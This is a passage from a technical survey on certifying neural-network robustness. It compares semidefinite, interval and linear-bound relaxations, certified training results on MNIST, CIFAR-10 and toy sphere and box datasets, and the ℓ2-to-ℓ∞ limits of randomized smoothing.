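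The boxes in the gap experiment, which contain an entire class, allow the input vectors a larger total squared length. The limit is 40 at d = 40, compared with at most 7.84 for an MNIST image at ε = 0.1. For the ball of radius 1, the limit is 1 for every d, which fits the finding that the SDP gap over the ball hardly grew.

Layer bounds keep the SDP tight on small boxes, but they exclude fewer fake solutions as the region grows and the neurons' ranges widen. In the hand calculation, they closed the gap because every neuron stayed off. If a neuron's input ranges from −5 to 5, the layer bounds are l = 0 and u = 5, and the extra constraint is P[z²] ≤ 5P[z]. At P[z] = 1, this allows P[z²] to reach 5, although the true value is 1.

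The benchmarks therefore show how the gap changes with the radius, but provide little evidence of how it changes with the input dimension d, which is 784 for every MNIST network and 3,072 for every CIFAR-10 network. Only the gap experiment varied d, and its results are absolute gaps for an SDP without layer bounds.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple tested several other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, on random networks of various sizes to see whether they could prove a bound at least as tight as the SDP's over a large box, of half-width 1. This became difficult for all of them at around 10 to 20 inputs and neurons per layer. A training method that needs a certificate over a box this large may therefore have to use the SDP bound even where it is loose.

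## Training networks with semidefinite certificates

A certificate can enter training as a penalty in the loss or as a condition that the finished network must meet. Either way, accuracy often falls, and it can do so for three reasons:

- true overlap: the regions around two points of different classes share an input, so no classifier can be right throughout both;
- a loose bound: an accurate and robust network exists, but the certificate rejects it;
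- failed optimisation: the certificate would accept some accurate network, but training does not find it.

A drop in accuracy may call for a smaller region, a tighter relaxation, or a better training algorithm, but it looks the same in all three cases. We can't learn anything about the relaxation from the drop until we rule out the region and the training algorithm as causes.

Whether the perturbation regions around two points of different classes overlap depends only on the data and the shape and size of the regions. The ℓ2 balls of radius ε overlap once the points are within 2ε of each other in ℓ2 distance, and the ℓ∞ boxes overlap once no coordinate differs by more than 2ε. Two points that differ by 0.6 in each of 100 coordinates are 6 apart in ℓ2 but 0.6 apart in ℓ∞, so their balls meet at ε = 3 and their boxes at ε = 0.3. At the same radius, requiring robustness over boxes can therefore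 reduce accuracy when requiring it over balls does not, even with a perfect certificate.

### Convex training: overlap without a gap

Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, trained networks for which the bound is exact and the optimisation cannot get stuck. They replaced ReLU with the polynomial

σ(y) = 0.09y² + 0.5y + 0.47,

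which roughly follows its shape. A network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼσ(uⱼᵀx), is then a quadratic function of x, so the S-lemma gives its exact worst case over an ℓ2 ball.

Training such a network is also a convex problem. If every uⱼ has length 1, the weights affect f only through the matrix A = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ, the vector b = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ and the number c = Σⱼ αⱼ, and f is linear in these three. For a training point xᵢ with label yᵢ = 1 or −1, let wᵢ be the lowest value of yᵢf over the ball around xᵢ. The S-lemma turns the definition of wᵢ into a semidefinite constraint that is linear in A, b, c, wᵢ and one multiplier. The semidefinite program minimises the average of max(0, 1 − wᵢ) plus a penalty on the size of the αⱼ. A solver can find its global minimum, and the neurons can be recovered from the solution. Kuelbs and colleagues prove that this minimum equals that of the original non-convex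 problem if the network has enough neurons, and 2(d + 1) are always enough.

On a small set of breast cancer records, accuracy on unperturbed test points stayed above 99% as ε rose from 0 to about 1.5, while the average distance from correctly classified points to the decision boundary grew. At larger ε, training smoothed the network too much, and above about 2.3 the network predicted the majority class for every input.

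Kuelbs and colleagues attribute the collapse to overlapping balls, which would have this effect because of how the loss is defined. If the balls around two points with opposite labels share an input p, then w₁ ≤ f(p) and w₂ ≤ −f(p), so the two losses add up to at least (1 − f(p)) + (1 + f(p)) = 2. A constant output of 1 also gives this pair a total loss of 2, with 0 for one point and 2 for the other. If every example of the rarer class has its own overlapping partner in the other class, no network can have a lower average loss than one that always predicts the majority class.

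Enlarging the region can therefore destroy accuracy even when the gap is zero. But the experiment does not show that overlap between the balls was the only cause. Kuelbs and colleagues do not report how many balls overlapped at each radius, and accuracy may have started to fall before any did, because a quadratic function can produce only simple boundaries.

The same networks did well against ℓ∞ perturbations, but the tests were weak. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.9, accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 15.0% for a network trained without protection. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once, at the original input, and moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction the gradient indicates is worst. This attack finds the true worst case only if the function is close to linear over the box.

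In *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021) give an idea of how much a one-step attack can miss. On mammography data, a network with convex training but no protection against attacks kept 43% accuracy under the one-step attack and 31% under PGD. The 76.4% is therefore an upper limit on the network's accuracy under stronger attacks, and it has no ℓ∞ certificate.

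Bai and colleagues also give a clear example of failed optimisation. They train ReLU networks with one hidden layer against ℓ∞ perturbations, and their program requires every neuron to stay either on or off throughout the box around each training point. The output is then linear on each box, so the worst case has a simple formula and the training problem is convex. The restriction excludes some good networks, so the program's minimum is only an upper bound on the best achievable loss.

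On 600 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, each reduced to 147 input values, the convex program reached a loss of 0.651. Ordinary training on PGD attacks stopped at 0.822, so it had failed to find a better network. Accuracy under PGD was 66.8% for the convex program and 62.4% for ordinary training.

On the mammography data, by contrast, the convex program had the higher loss, at 0.966 against 0.696 for PGD training. The restriction outweighed the gain from better optimisation. The convex program's accuracy was still slightly higher under PGD attack, at 75.7% against 74.0%, but slightly lower on unperturbed data, which Bai and colleagues attribute to overlapping boxes.

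### Handwritten digits: a small box around each image

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained a network with a semidefinite bound on its gradient instead of its output. The bound applies to networks with one hidden layer and to ℓ∞ perturbations. It is simpler than the SDP relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth, which they developed shortly afterward.

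Let f be the lead of a wrong class over the right one, with f(x) = vᵀReLU(Wx). On the way from x to a perturbed input x̃ in the box, no coordinate moves by more than ε. The output can therefore rise by at most ε times the largest gradient along the way:

f(x̃) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. As Wang and colleagues later did, Raghunathan and colleagues bound this gradient over all patterns s of on and off neurons, including those that no input produces. With signs t for the absolute values, the problem is to maximise

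tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s.

Each entry of s lies between 0 and 1, and each entry of t between −1 and 1. Raghunathan and colleagues relax this bilinear problem as in the Max-Cut relaxation. They rescale s to lie between −1 and 1, then replace the outer product of the vector (1, t, s) with itself by a positive semidefinite matrix P whose diagonal entries are at most 1. The bound is f(x) plus ε/4 times the maximum of trace(MP) over all such P, where M is built from the weights.

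The SDP depends on the weights but not on the image, so one solution for each pair of classes serves the whole test set, but the bound ignores where the image lies. The semidefinite step overstates the maximum by at most a factor of K_G, but the error from the earlier steps has no such limit. For the hand-made box classifier, the gradient bound at the centre is εd, although the true worst case is 0 for ε up to 1. At ε = 0.1 and d = 40, the gradient bound is 4, while the later SDP without layer bounds gives 0.2.

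Training directly on this bound would mean solving an SDP after every change in the weights. Duality avoids this. For any vector c with one entry per row of P,

max trace(MP) ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σᵢ max(cᵢ, 0),

where D is the number of rows and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all eigenvalues are negative. With the best c, the two sides are equal. Raghunathan and colleagues add the right-hand side to the classification loss and lower the total by gradient descent on the weights and c together. The gradient requires only the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue. Since any c gives a valid bound, training produces a certificate as it goes along, and in their tests it was almost as tight as the one from a full solution of the SDP. For a network not trained this way, the full solutions took about eight hours.

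The network had 500 hidden neurons and misclassified 4.2% of unperturbed MNIST test images. At ε = 0.1, PGD raised the error to between 15% and 16%, and the certificate proved that no attack could raise it above 35%. The table compares this network with one of the same design that Kolter and Wong trained with linear bounds.

| Training | Robust accuracy under PGD | Certified by the SDP on the gradient | Certified by linear bounds |
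|---|---|---|---|
| With the SDP bound | 85% | 65% | 1% |
| With linear bounds | 78% | 7% | 74% |

Each bound works well only on the network trained with it. To see why, compare what training minimises in each case:

certified bound = true worst case + gap,
attack bound = true worst case − shortfall,

where the shortfall is the amount by which the attack misses the true worst case. Lowering the certified bound lowers the gap as well as the worst case, so training moves away from networks on which the bound is loose. Lowering the attack bound can instead increase the shortfall, which produces a network that this particular attack fails to break but another may not. Shrinking all the weights would also reduce the gap, but the classification loss prevents this because it rises when the scores are too close together. Nothing in the process makes any other certificate tight.

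Training did not close the gap completely, and the certificate left 20% of the test images undecided. The later SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues certified 80% of the test images on this network, including about three quarters of the undecided ones. Most of the shortfall in certified accuracy was therefore due to a loose bound.

The loss in actual robustness was smaller. A network of the same size trained on PGD attacks had an error of 11% under PGD, compared with 16% for the certified one. Because PGD attacks failed against that network on the other 89% of images, overlap is unlikely to explain much of the loss. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed most of the remaining gap between their network and the best ones of the time to its having only one hidden layer. Kolter and Wong's linear bounds extended to deeper networks, and certified an error of at most 5.7% for a four-layer network at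 the same ε.

### One certificate for a whole class

Soletskyi and Dalrymple set a harder condition, requiring the SDP to certify f ≤ 0 over the entire unit ball or unit box, which contains the whole inner class. Every outer point lies outside this region, so overlap does not affect the experiment.

They also used the dual. Let θ stand for all weights and biases, and let λ be a list of multipliers, one for each constraint of the SDP. From θ and λ one can compute a number B and a symmetric matrix M, both linear in λ. Whenever M is positive semidefinite, B is a certified bound. Training then means solving

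minimise the classification loss of θ, subject to B ≤ 0 and M positive semidefinite,

over θ and λ at the same time.

For this they used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which breaks a problem into parts, updates one part at a time and makes disagreement between the parts increasingly expensive. The parts here are the weights, the multipliers λ and a separate matrix S, which is always positive semidefinite and should end up equal to M. A matrix K and a number p act as prices on violating the two constraints. The algorithm repeats seven steps:

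1. Holding the weights fixed, solve a linear system for the best λ.
2. Correct M by a multiple of K, compute the eigenvalues and set the negative ones to zero. The result is the new S.
3. Adjust K in proportion to the difference that remains between M and S.
4. If this difference is larger than a tolerance δ, return to step 1 without changing the weights.
5. Work out how far B lies below 0, if it does.
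6. Raise the price p if B is above 0, and let it decay if B is safely below.
7. Take one gradient step on the weights to reduce the loss and the priced violations together. Then recompute M and B and return to step 1.

Steps 1 to 3 repair the certificate after each change in the weights, and step 7 changes the weights to make a better certificate possible. The computation in each round grows with the cube of the number of rows in M.

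Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, had already trained networks with ADMM under a semidefinite constraint. They kept two copies of the weights. Gradient descent fitted one copy to the data, a full SDP kept the other within a chosen limit on the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, and the multipliers pulled the two together. The second copy satisfied the limit throughout training. They note that convergence of the whole procedure is hard to analyse because a neural network's loss is not convex. The same difficulty applies to Soletskyi and Dalrymple's version.

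In Soletskyi and Dalrymple's runs, the tolerance δ was critical. If δ was too large, B no longer approached the true SDP bound and the trained network was unsafe. If it was too small, the algorithm spent nearly all its time on the certificate and hardly changed the weights. They searched automatically for good settings and reported the best safe network for each size. Because the bound from ADMM is imprecise, they recomputed it at the end with a standard solver.

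### The ball: no decline up to 40 dimensions

All the networks had two hidden layers of 3d neurons each. The largest, at d = 40, had about 20,000 parameters. The networks are proven to classify every inner-class point correctly, so all errors in the table are misclassified outer-class points.

| d | Accuracy | Outer class correct | Training time | Verification by SDP | Verification by α,β-CROWN |
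|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8% | 83.6% | 35 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 7 | 95.3% | 90.6% | 19 s | 0.6 s | 14.3 s |
| 8 | 93.4% | 86.8% | 22 s | 3 s | 106 s |
| 10 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 48 s | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
| 20 | 93.0% | 86.0% | 206 s | 10.4 s | timed out |
| 40 | 91.8% | 83.6% | 1,209 s | 163 s | timed out |

Accuracy varies between sizes but shows no downward trend. Between d = 7 and d = 10, α,β-CROWN takes about eight times as long with each added dimension, because it has to split the problem into more cases. Some of this slowness comes from the linear bounds α,β-CROWN used for balls in 2024, which Chiu and colleagues have since tightened with SDP-CROWN.

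The ball networks still misclassify between 6% and 17% of the outer sphere. The relaxation does not make these errors unavoidable, as another calculation shows. Suppose a network with one hidden layer averages ReLU(uᵀx) over very many unit vectors u spread evenly in all directions. Its output depends almost only on the length of x, and for large d it is about 0.399‖x‖/√d.

If y is the vector entering a neuron, the neuron contributes at most (y·e + ‖y‖)/2 to the SDP's value, as in the hand calculation. The y·e terms for opposite directions u and −u cancel. The average of ‖y‖² over all directions is the total squared length of the input vectors divided by d, which is at most 1/d on the unit ball. The average of ‖y‖ is therefore at most 1/√d, so the certified bound is at most 0.5/√d.

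On the outer sphere, the output is about 1.3 × 0.399/√d = 0.519/√d. With the threshold at 0.5/√d, the SDP certifies the unit ball, and the network classifies every outer point correctly. The margin is wider in lower dimensions. When d is large, this construction needs an outer radius above about 1.253, so the 1.3 that Gilmer and colleagues chose arbitrarily is just large enough.

A perfect certified classifier for the spheres therefore exists in every dimension. It may need far more than the 3d neurons per layer that Soletskyi and Dalrymple allowed, so their networks may have been too small. Alternatively, training may have failed to find better weights.

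### The box: accuracy falls from 98.6% to 61.7%

The same training method gave much worse results on the box dataset, although ADMM ran for longer. Soletskyi and Dalrymple report accuracies of 98.6%, 88.1%, 82.5% and 61.7% at d = 2, 3, 4 and 5. Labelling every point "inner" would give 50% accuracy, so if recall on the inner class was perfect, the d = 5 network correctly classified only 23% of the outer class.

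The two versions are directly comparable only at d = 5, where the networks have the same size. There, the ball network reached 91.8% after 5,000 iterations, and the box network reached 61.7% after 20,000. Nobody knows how the box networks would do at d = 10 or 40.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the SDP bound is too imprecise here to guide the training, but neither their measured gaps nor their theorem establishes this. The cause could instead be that the box rule is harder to learn, that ADMM failed, or that their SDP leaves out the layer bounds.

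We can test part of this without training anything. The hand calculation produced a condition that holds for every network which the SDP without layer bounds certifies on the unit box. There must be fixed numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that the network puts x in the outer class only if

Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ² > Σᵢ λᵢ.

Some of the outer class fails this test for any choice of the λᵢ. If the data are spread evenly over the surface of the box, the best choice is the one for which the smallest share of the surface fails. At d = 2, this is λ₁ ≈ 1.45λ₂. The network can then classify both vertical sides correctly, but it must misclassify the middle 56% of each horizontal side, which lowers the earlier limit on accuracy from 89% to 86%. At d = 5, the best choice puts all the weight on one coordinate.

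| d | Reported accuracy | Highest accuracy that the SDP without layer bounds permits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.6% | about 86% |
| 3 | 88.1% | about 76% |
| 4 | 82.5% | about 71% |
| 5 | 61.7% | about 69% |

The limit falls as d rises. At d = 5, the relaxation alone causes a loss of at least 31 percentage points. This supports Soletskyi and Dalrymple's suspicion that the bound is at fault, but the mechanism is simpler than poor guidance during training. No accurate network satisfies the condition, so even a perfect optimiser would fail to find one.

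The table also gives reason to doubt the reported figures, which at d = 2, 3 and 4 are higher than an exact certificate would allow. Either these networks met the condition only within a numerical tolerance, which is easier when the outputs are very small, or the program contained constraints that the paper does not list. The paper reports recall and verification times for the ball but not for the box. The measured decline from 98.6% to 61.7% may therefore reflect changes in how closely ADMM enforced the constraint as well as the constraint itself.

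Failed optimisation could account for all, some or none of the remaining 7 points or so at d = 5, because 69% is only an upper limit and the SDP may rule out more.

A shortage of neurons does not explain the result, because the hand-made box classifier needs 10 neurons at d = 5 and the trained network had 15 in each of two layers. Gradient descent may still have trouble finding such a classifier. Training the same network on the box data without a certificate would show whether it does, but Soletskyi and Dalrymple do not report this control.

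The missing layer bounds matter most. The hand calculation showed that a perfect classifier passes when they are included. The box networks therefore had to lose accuracy because of this version of the relaxation, not because of boxes or semidefinite relaxations in general.

Adding layer bounds to the training would be a modest change, but it might not work. The bounds depend on the weights, so training would have to recompute them after each step and include them in the gradient. At the start of training, most neurons can switch on and off within a region as large as the unit box, so layer bounds exclude few fake solutions. Training would have to move from such a network to one whose neurons mostly stay off inside the box. Nobody appears to have published this experiment or a direct replication of the original.

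### Semidefinite training since 2024

The closest later work, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025), concerns ℓ2 perturbations. It also uses ADMM with a semidefinite constraint, and it limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Pauli and colleagues had to fix the multipliers in advance to keep the constraint convex in the weights. Ul Abdeen and colleagues change variables so that the constraint is jointly convex in the transformed weights and the multipliers. The link between the original and transformed weights is still not convex, and they say convergence to the best solution is not guaranteed.

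On MNIST, ul Abdeen and colleagues' network had 97.1% accuracy and a certified Lipschitz constant of 9.8, while ordinary training gave 96.5% and 140.6. The constants alone don't show how robust the networks are, because dividing the ordinary network's output weights by 14 would lower its constant to about 10 without changing any classification. They report no certified accuracy. The semidefinite step also limits the size of the network, because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For larger networks, they check a separate constraint for each layer in randomly chosen directions, which gives a bound that holds only with high probability.

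*Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (2022) enforces such constraints with a logarithmic barrier instead of ADMM. The barrier is a penalty that grows without limit as the weights approach the edge of the permitted set. If training starts inside the set and takes small enough steps, the weights stay inside it. This would avoid a loose tolerance δ, but it cannot help when the permitted set contains no accurate network.

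Soletskyi and Dalrymple wanted certificates over large regions for use in control. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) takes a different approach to that problem, training neural certificates for control systems subject to random disturbances. It divides the state space into cells, computes interval bounds on each and trains until the total violation is zero, which proves the property everywhere. The bounds can be crude because the cells are small, but the number of cells needed rises steeply with the dimension.

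Interval bounds have also remained the usual choice for training image classifiers. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes this to how well they optimise, even though they are relatively loose. A tighter bound reduces the accuracy lost to looseness, but training can lose that accuracy again if the bound is harder to optimise.

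## Training with interval bounds, and certifying by random noise: does ℓ∞ still come off worse?

Semidefinite bounds did worse for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2, both in the measured gaps and in training. But training with interval and linear bounds lowers accuracy more for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞. This suggests that ℓ∞ perturbations are not harder to protect against with every method.

### Linear and interval training under both norms

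De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, ran the same comparison under both norms. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. Within each dataset, every method used the same basic network design, except that Fast-IBP added a normalisation step at each layer. The baseline was adversarial training, which trains on attacked inputs and gives no certificate. They compared it with four relaxations:

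- COAP, the linear bounds of Kolter and Wong from the previous section, and the tightest of the four;
- CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals in the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output;
- IBP, plain interval training;
- Fast-IBP, interval training with different starting weights and a shorter schedule.

Standard error is the share of unperturbed test images that the network misclassifies. Robust error is the share it misclassifies under AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks. Neither measure uses a certificate, so a loose bound can raise them only by making the trained network worse.

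On CIFAR-10, the best relaxation's robust error was 4.9 percentage points higher than adversarial training's at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and 14.9 points higher at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Because this comparison depends on the choice of radii, the table instead pairs settings from the same experiments in which adversarial training has nearly the same robust error under both norms.

| Dataset | Region | Adversarial training | Best relaxation | Difference |
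|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.2 | 4.5% | 3.2% (Fast-IBP) | −1.3 |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.0 | 4.8% | 19.3% (COAP) | +14.5 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 9.5% | 5.8% (Fast-IBP) | −3.7 |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.25 | 9.2% | 30.2% (COAP) | +21.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 37.8% | 42.7% (COAP) | +4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 | 38.6% | 63.0% (COAP) | +24.4 |

In all three pairs, the penalty in robust error is much larger under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. On MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations, the best relaxation has lower robust error than adversarial training at every radius tested. The penalty in standard error is also larger under ℓ2. In the CIFAR-10 pair, adversarial training misclassifies about 17% of unperturbed images under either norm, while COAP misclassifies about 33% under ℓ∞ and 57% under ℓ2. On Tiny ImageNet, where COAP was too computationally demanding to run, certified training was worse than adversarial training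 under both norms, by up to 35 points in standard error and 20 in robust error.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty in robust error under ℓ2 perturbations grows steadily, from 1.6 points at 9/255 to 7.0, 14.9 and 24.4 as the radius doubles three times. Under ℓ∞, it rises from 4.9 points at 2/255 to 7.9 at 4/255, then reverses at 8/255, where Fast-IBP has a robust error of 67.5% and adversarial training 69.8%. But Fast-IBP's standard error at that radius is 54%, against 24% for adversarial training.

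The small networks may explain that reversal at 8/255. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer convolutional network with a loss that includes interval bounds, and compared it with an adversarially trained network of the same design. At 8/255, the certified network had 36.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the adversarially trained one had 42.0%. On MNIST, the certified network was still 0.8 points ahead at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, but 0.4 points behind at 0.1. The ℓ∞ advantage of certified training on MNIST has therefore shrunk since 2023 and now appears only at the larger radius.

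### Why the ball costs more

De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the penalty to the number of neurons that can switch between on and off within the region, because linear and interval bounds are loose for these neurons. They found that both the number and the penalty rise when the radius grows, when the two classes lie closer together, or when the region reaches further along the shortest path to the other class.

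To test the last factor, they replaced the ball with k line segments through the data point, in random perpendicular directions. Adding directions makes it more likely that one of them points towards the other class, without changing the radius. On concentric spheres in 10 dimensions, the gap between COAP and adversarial training grew to 25 points in standard error and 45 in robust error. The attack was exact, because a search along k lines can find the worst input.

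Alignment does not explain the difference between the two norms, however. De Bartolomeis and colleagues define it as the cosine of the angle between the shortest path and the best-aligned perturbation in the region. The ℓ2 ball and the ℓ∞ box both contain perturbations in every direction, so alignment is 1 for both. The evidence on switching neurons is also correlational because, as they point out, nobody can change the number of such neurons and leave everything else fixed.

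For interval bounds, the reason is more direct. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes each step as enclosing a layer's output in a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Suppose the first layer adds 1 to each of 100 coordinates, so that every neuron stays on within radius 1 of zero, and the second layer sums the results and subtracts 100. The output is the sum of the original coordinates. The interval bound is 100 in both norms. That is the true worst case on the ℓ∞ box, but the worst case on the ℓ2 ball is 10.

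Training can reduce this loss more on the box than on the ball. If each neuron depends on a single coordinate, the layer turns a box into another box, and the intervals describe it exactly. No invertible matrix turns a ball into a box in two or more dimensions, so the intervals always include points outside the ball's image. COAP is less affected because it carries its linear bounds back to the input, where the maximum of a linear function over a ball has a simple exact formula. This is consistent with its lead on the ball.

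### Why looser bounds can train better networks

On boxes, a tighter relaxation is often worse for training, even though it certifies more inputs on a given network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Defenses*, call this the paradox of certified training. They first measured each relaxation's tightness on a network with ordinary training, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. Then they trained new networks with each relaxation and certified them with the same one.

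| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Intervals for switching neurons only | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, without an added interval loss | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Linear bounds as in COAP | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the order to two properties that affect gradient descent.

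The first is continuity, which means that a small change in the weights should not make the bound jump. CROWN, the forerunner of α-CROWN, violates this because it chooses between two lower lines for each switching neuron. Take z = ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1 and a single weight w. If w is just below 0, more of the neuron's input range lies below zero than above it, and CROWN uses z ≥ 0. If w is just above 0, it uses z ≥ x + w. Since x can be −1, the lower bound on z drops from 0 to about −1 as w rises past 0, although the true minimum is 0 on both sides. The gradient does not reflect this drop, and in a large network such jumps occur at many neurons.

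The second property is sensitivity. When the first layer's weights move by δ in a fixed direction, interval bounds change linearly with δ as long as no neuron changes its status. Linear bounds change as a ratio of two polynomials in δ, because the slope of each upper line depends on the neuron's range. With M neurons per layer, the degree of these polynomials can reach 2M after one hidden layer, and each further layer can multiply it by 3M. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the limit is 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

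Every relaxation that did worse than intervals had at least one of these faults, but five relaxations are too few to separate the two effects or rule out others. Jovanović and colleagues also tested two relaxations that are both tight and continuous, using a very small network on a toy problem. These certified about 52.4% of inputs, compared with at most 50.5% for the other methods.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tests the explanation more directly by replacing the training loss with its average over random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and small local optima. Training this way with tight relaxations beat the previous best methods on the same network in many settings, which is good evidence that the obstacle was optimisation rather than tightness itself.

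The 2021 experiments covered only ℓ∞ perturbations, at fairly large radii. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found no such paradox for ℓ2 balls, or for ℓ∞ boxes on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In both cases, COAP did best. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, its robust error was 44.7%, compared with 68.0% for IBP and 84.9% for Fast-IBP. Even there, tightness did not fully explain the results, since CROWN-IBP has tighter bounds than IBP but had a higher error, 78.0%. They also measured error under attack, whereas the paradox concerns certified accuracy.

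Current methods use loose bounds for training and tight ones for verification. The training loss combines an attack bound with an interval bound, and a verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks the finished network. On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues varied the weight of the interval term between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering it raised accuracy on both unperturbed and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply. Some interval training is necessary to make the network verifiable. Their adversarially trained networks resisted many attacks, but the verifier failed on all of the first ten images it tried, even with over 16 minutes for each.

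On CIFAR-10, combining the two bounds helps much more at radius 2/255 than at 8/255. Melis and colleagues certified 65.1% of images at 2/255, against 56.0% for pure interval training. At 8/255, the figures were 35.8% and 35.3%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports a similar pattern over six training runs, with its method improving certified accuracy by about 0.9 points at 2/255 but making no clear difference at 8/255. Its author suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

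The paradox does not explain why SDP training fails under ℓ∞ perturbations, where the SDP without layer bounds permits no accurate network.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing works without any relaxation of the network. It takes an existing classifier, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, and classifies many noisy copies. The class with the most votes is the answer of the new, smoothed classifier. Let p_A be the winning class's share of the votes, p_B the runner-up's share, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal number. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, state the standard result: the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

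r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Moving the input by a distance s moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by s. The winning class loses the most votes if its region ends at a plane perpendicular to the move. Its share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). The runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + s/σ). These two shares are equal when s = r, so the winning class keeps its lead at any smaller distance. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

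The method works with any classifier, however large, because it uses only the votes. But each certificate requires many runs of the network, and it holds only with high probability because the vote shares are estimated from a sample.

Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the certified region is a ball. To certify a box of half-width ε, the ball must contain its corners, which lie at distance ε√d from the center. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 input values, so √d is about 55.4 and the radius of 0.64 becomes 0.0116, or about 3/255. Reaching 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. If one class gets 90% of the votes and another gets 10%, that radius requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.36, which is more than the full pixel range of 0 to 1.

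No certificate computed from the same votes can avoid this loss, as a small example shows. Suppose one binary classifier compares x₁ with a threshold, another compares the sum of all coordinates with a threshold, and an input lies at ℓ2 distance r from each boundary. The votes are then identical, with p_A = Φ(r/σ), and smoothing certifies exactly r in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, the first classifier tolerates a change of r in every coordinate, but the second tolerates only r/√d. A certificate that depends only on the votes must give both classifiers the same radius, so it cannot exceed r/√d.

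Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem in general. Awasthi and colleagues report that three papers in 2020 proved lower bounds showing that, in the worst case, smoothing-based methods cannot beat the factor of √d for ℓ∞ perturbations. These include one paper by Blum, Dick, Manoj and Zhang and another by Kumar, Levine, Goldstein and Feizi.

These results limit certificates that treat the classifier as a black box, but they do not show that ℓ∞ robustness is unattainable. A method that uses the weights can distinguish the two classifiers in the example, and interval bounds certify the full ℓ∞ radius of both. Converting an ℓ2 certificate to an ℓ∞ one can also be good enough in practice when the ℓ∞ box is small. At 2/255, the conversion needs an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports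 that earlier work used it to obtain state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates.

### A partial way round, through low-rank projections

Awasthi and colleagues reduce the loss by discarding most of the input's directions before classification. Let Π be the matrix that projects an image onto a chosen subspace of dimension k, and let the classifier use only Πx. A perturbation then matters only through its projection. If every coordinate changes by at most ε, the projected image moves by at most ε times

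‖Π‖ = the largest length of Πx over the box of half-width 1.

The divisor in the conversion is now ‖Π‖ instead of √d. It lies between √k and √d and is small if the subspace's vectors are concentrated on few coordinates. For photographs, such subspaces exist after a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns.

Because Π is a projection, the squared length of Πx equals xᵀΠx, so finding ‖Π‖ means maximising a convex quadratic over a box. For that problem, the SDP's value is at most π/2 times the true maximum. Certification requires an upper bound on ‖Π‖, and the SDP gives one that is too large by a factor of at most √(π/2), or about 1.25. To solve the SDP quickly, Awasthi and colleagues give each coordinate a weight, find the largest eigenvalue of the reweighted matrix, and raise the weights of coordinates whose constraints the solution violates. Every choice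 of weights gives a valid bound, so they can stop at any time.

On CIFAR-10, they kept 200 dimensions for each colour channel, 600 in all, and obtained a bound of 30.2 for ‖Π‖. Dividing by 30.2 instead of 55.4 makes the certified ℓ∞ radius 1.8 times as large for the same ℓ2 radius. The smallest possible divisor for 600 dimensions is √600, about 24.5, so a different subspace of this size could increase the radius only a little more.

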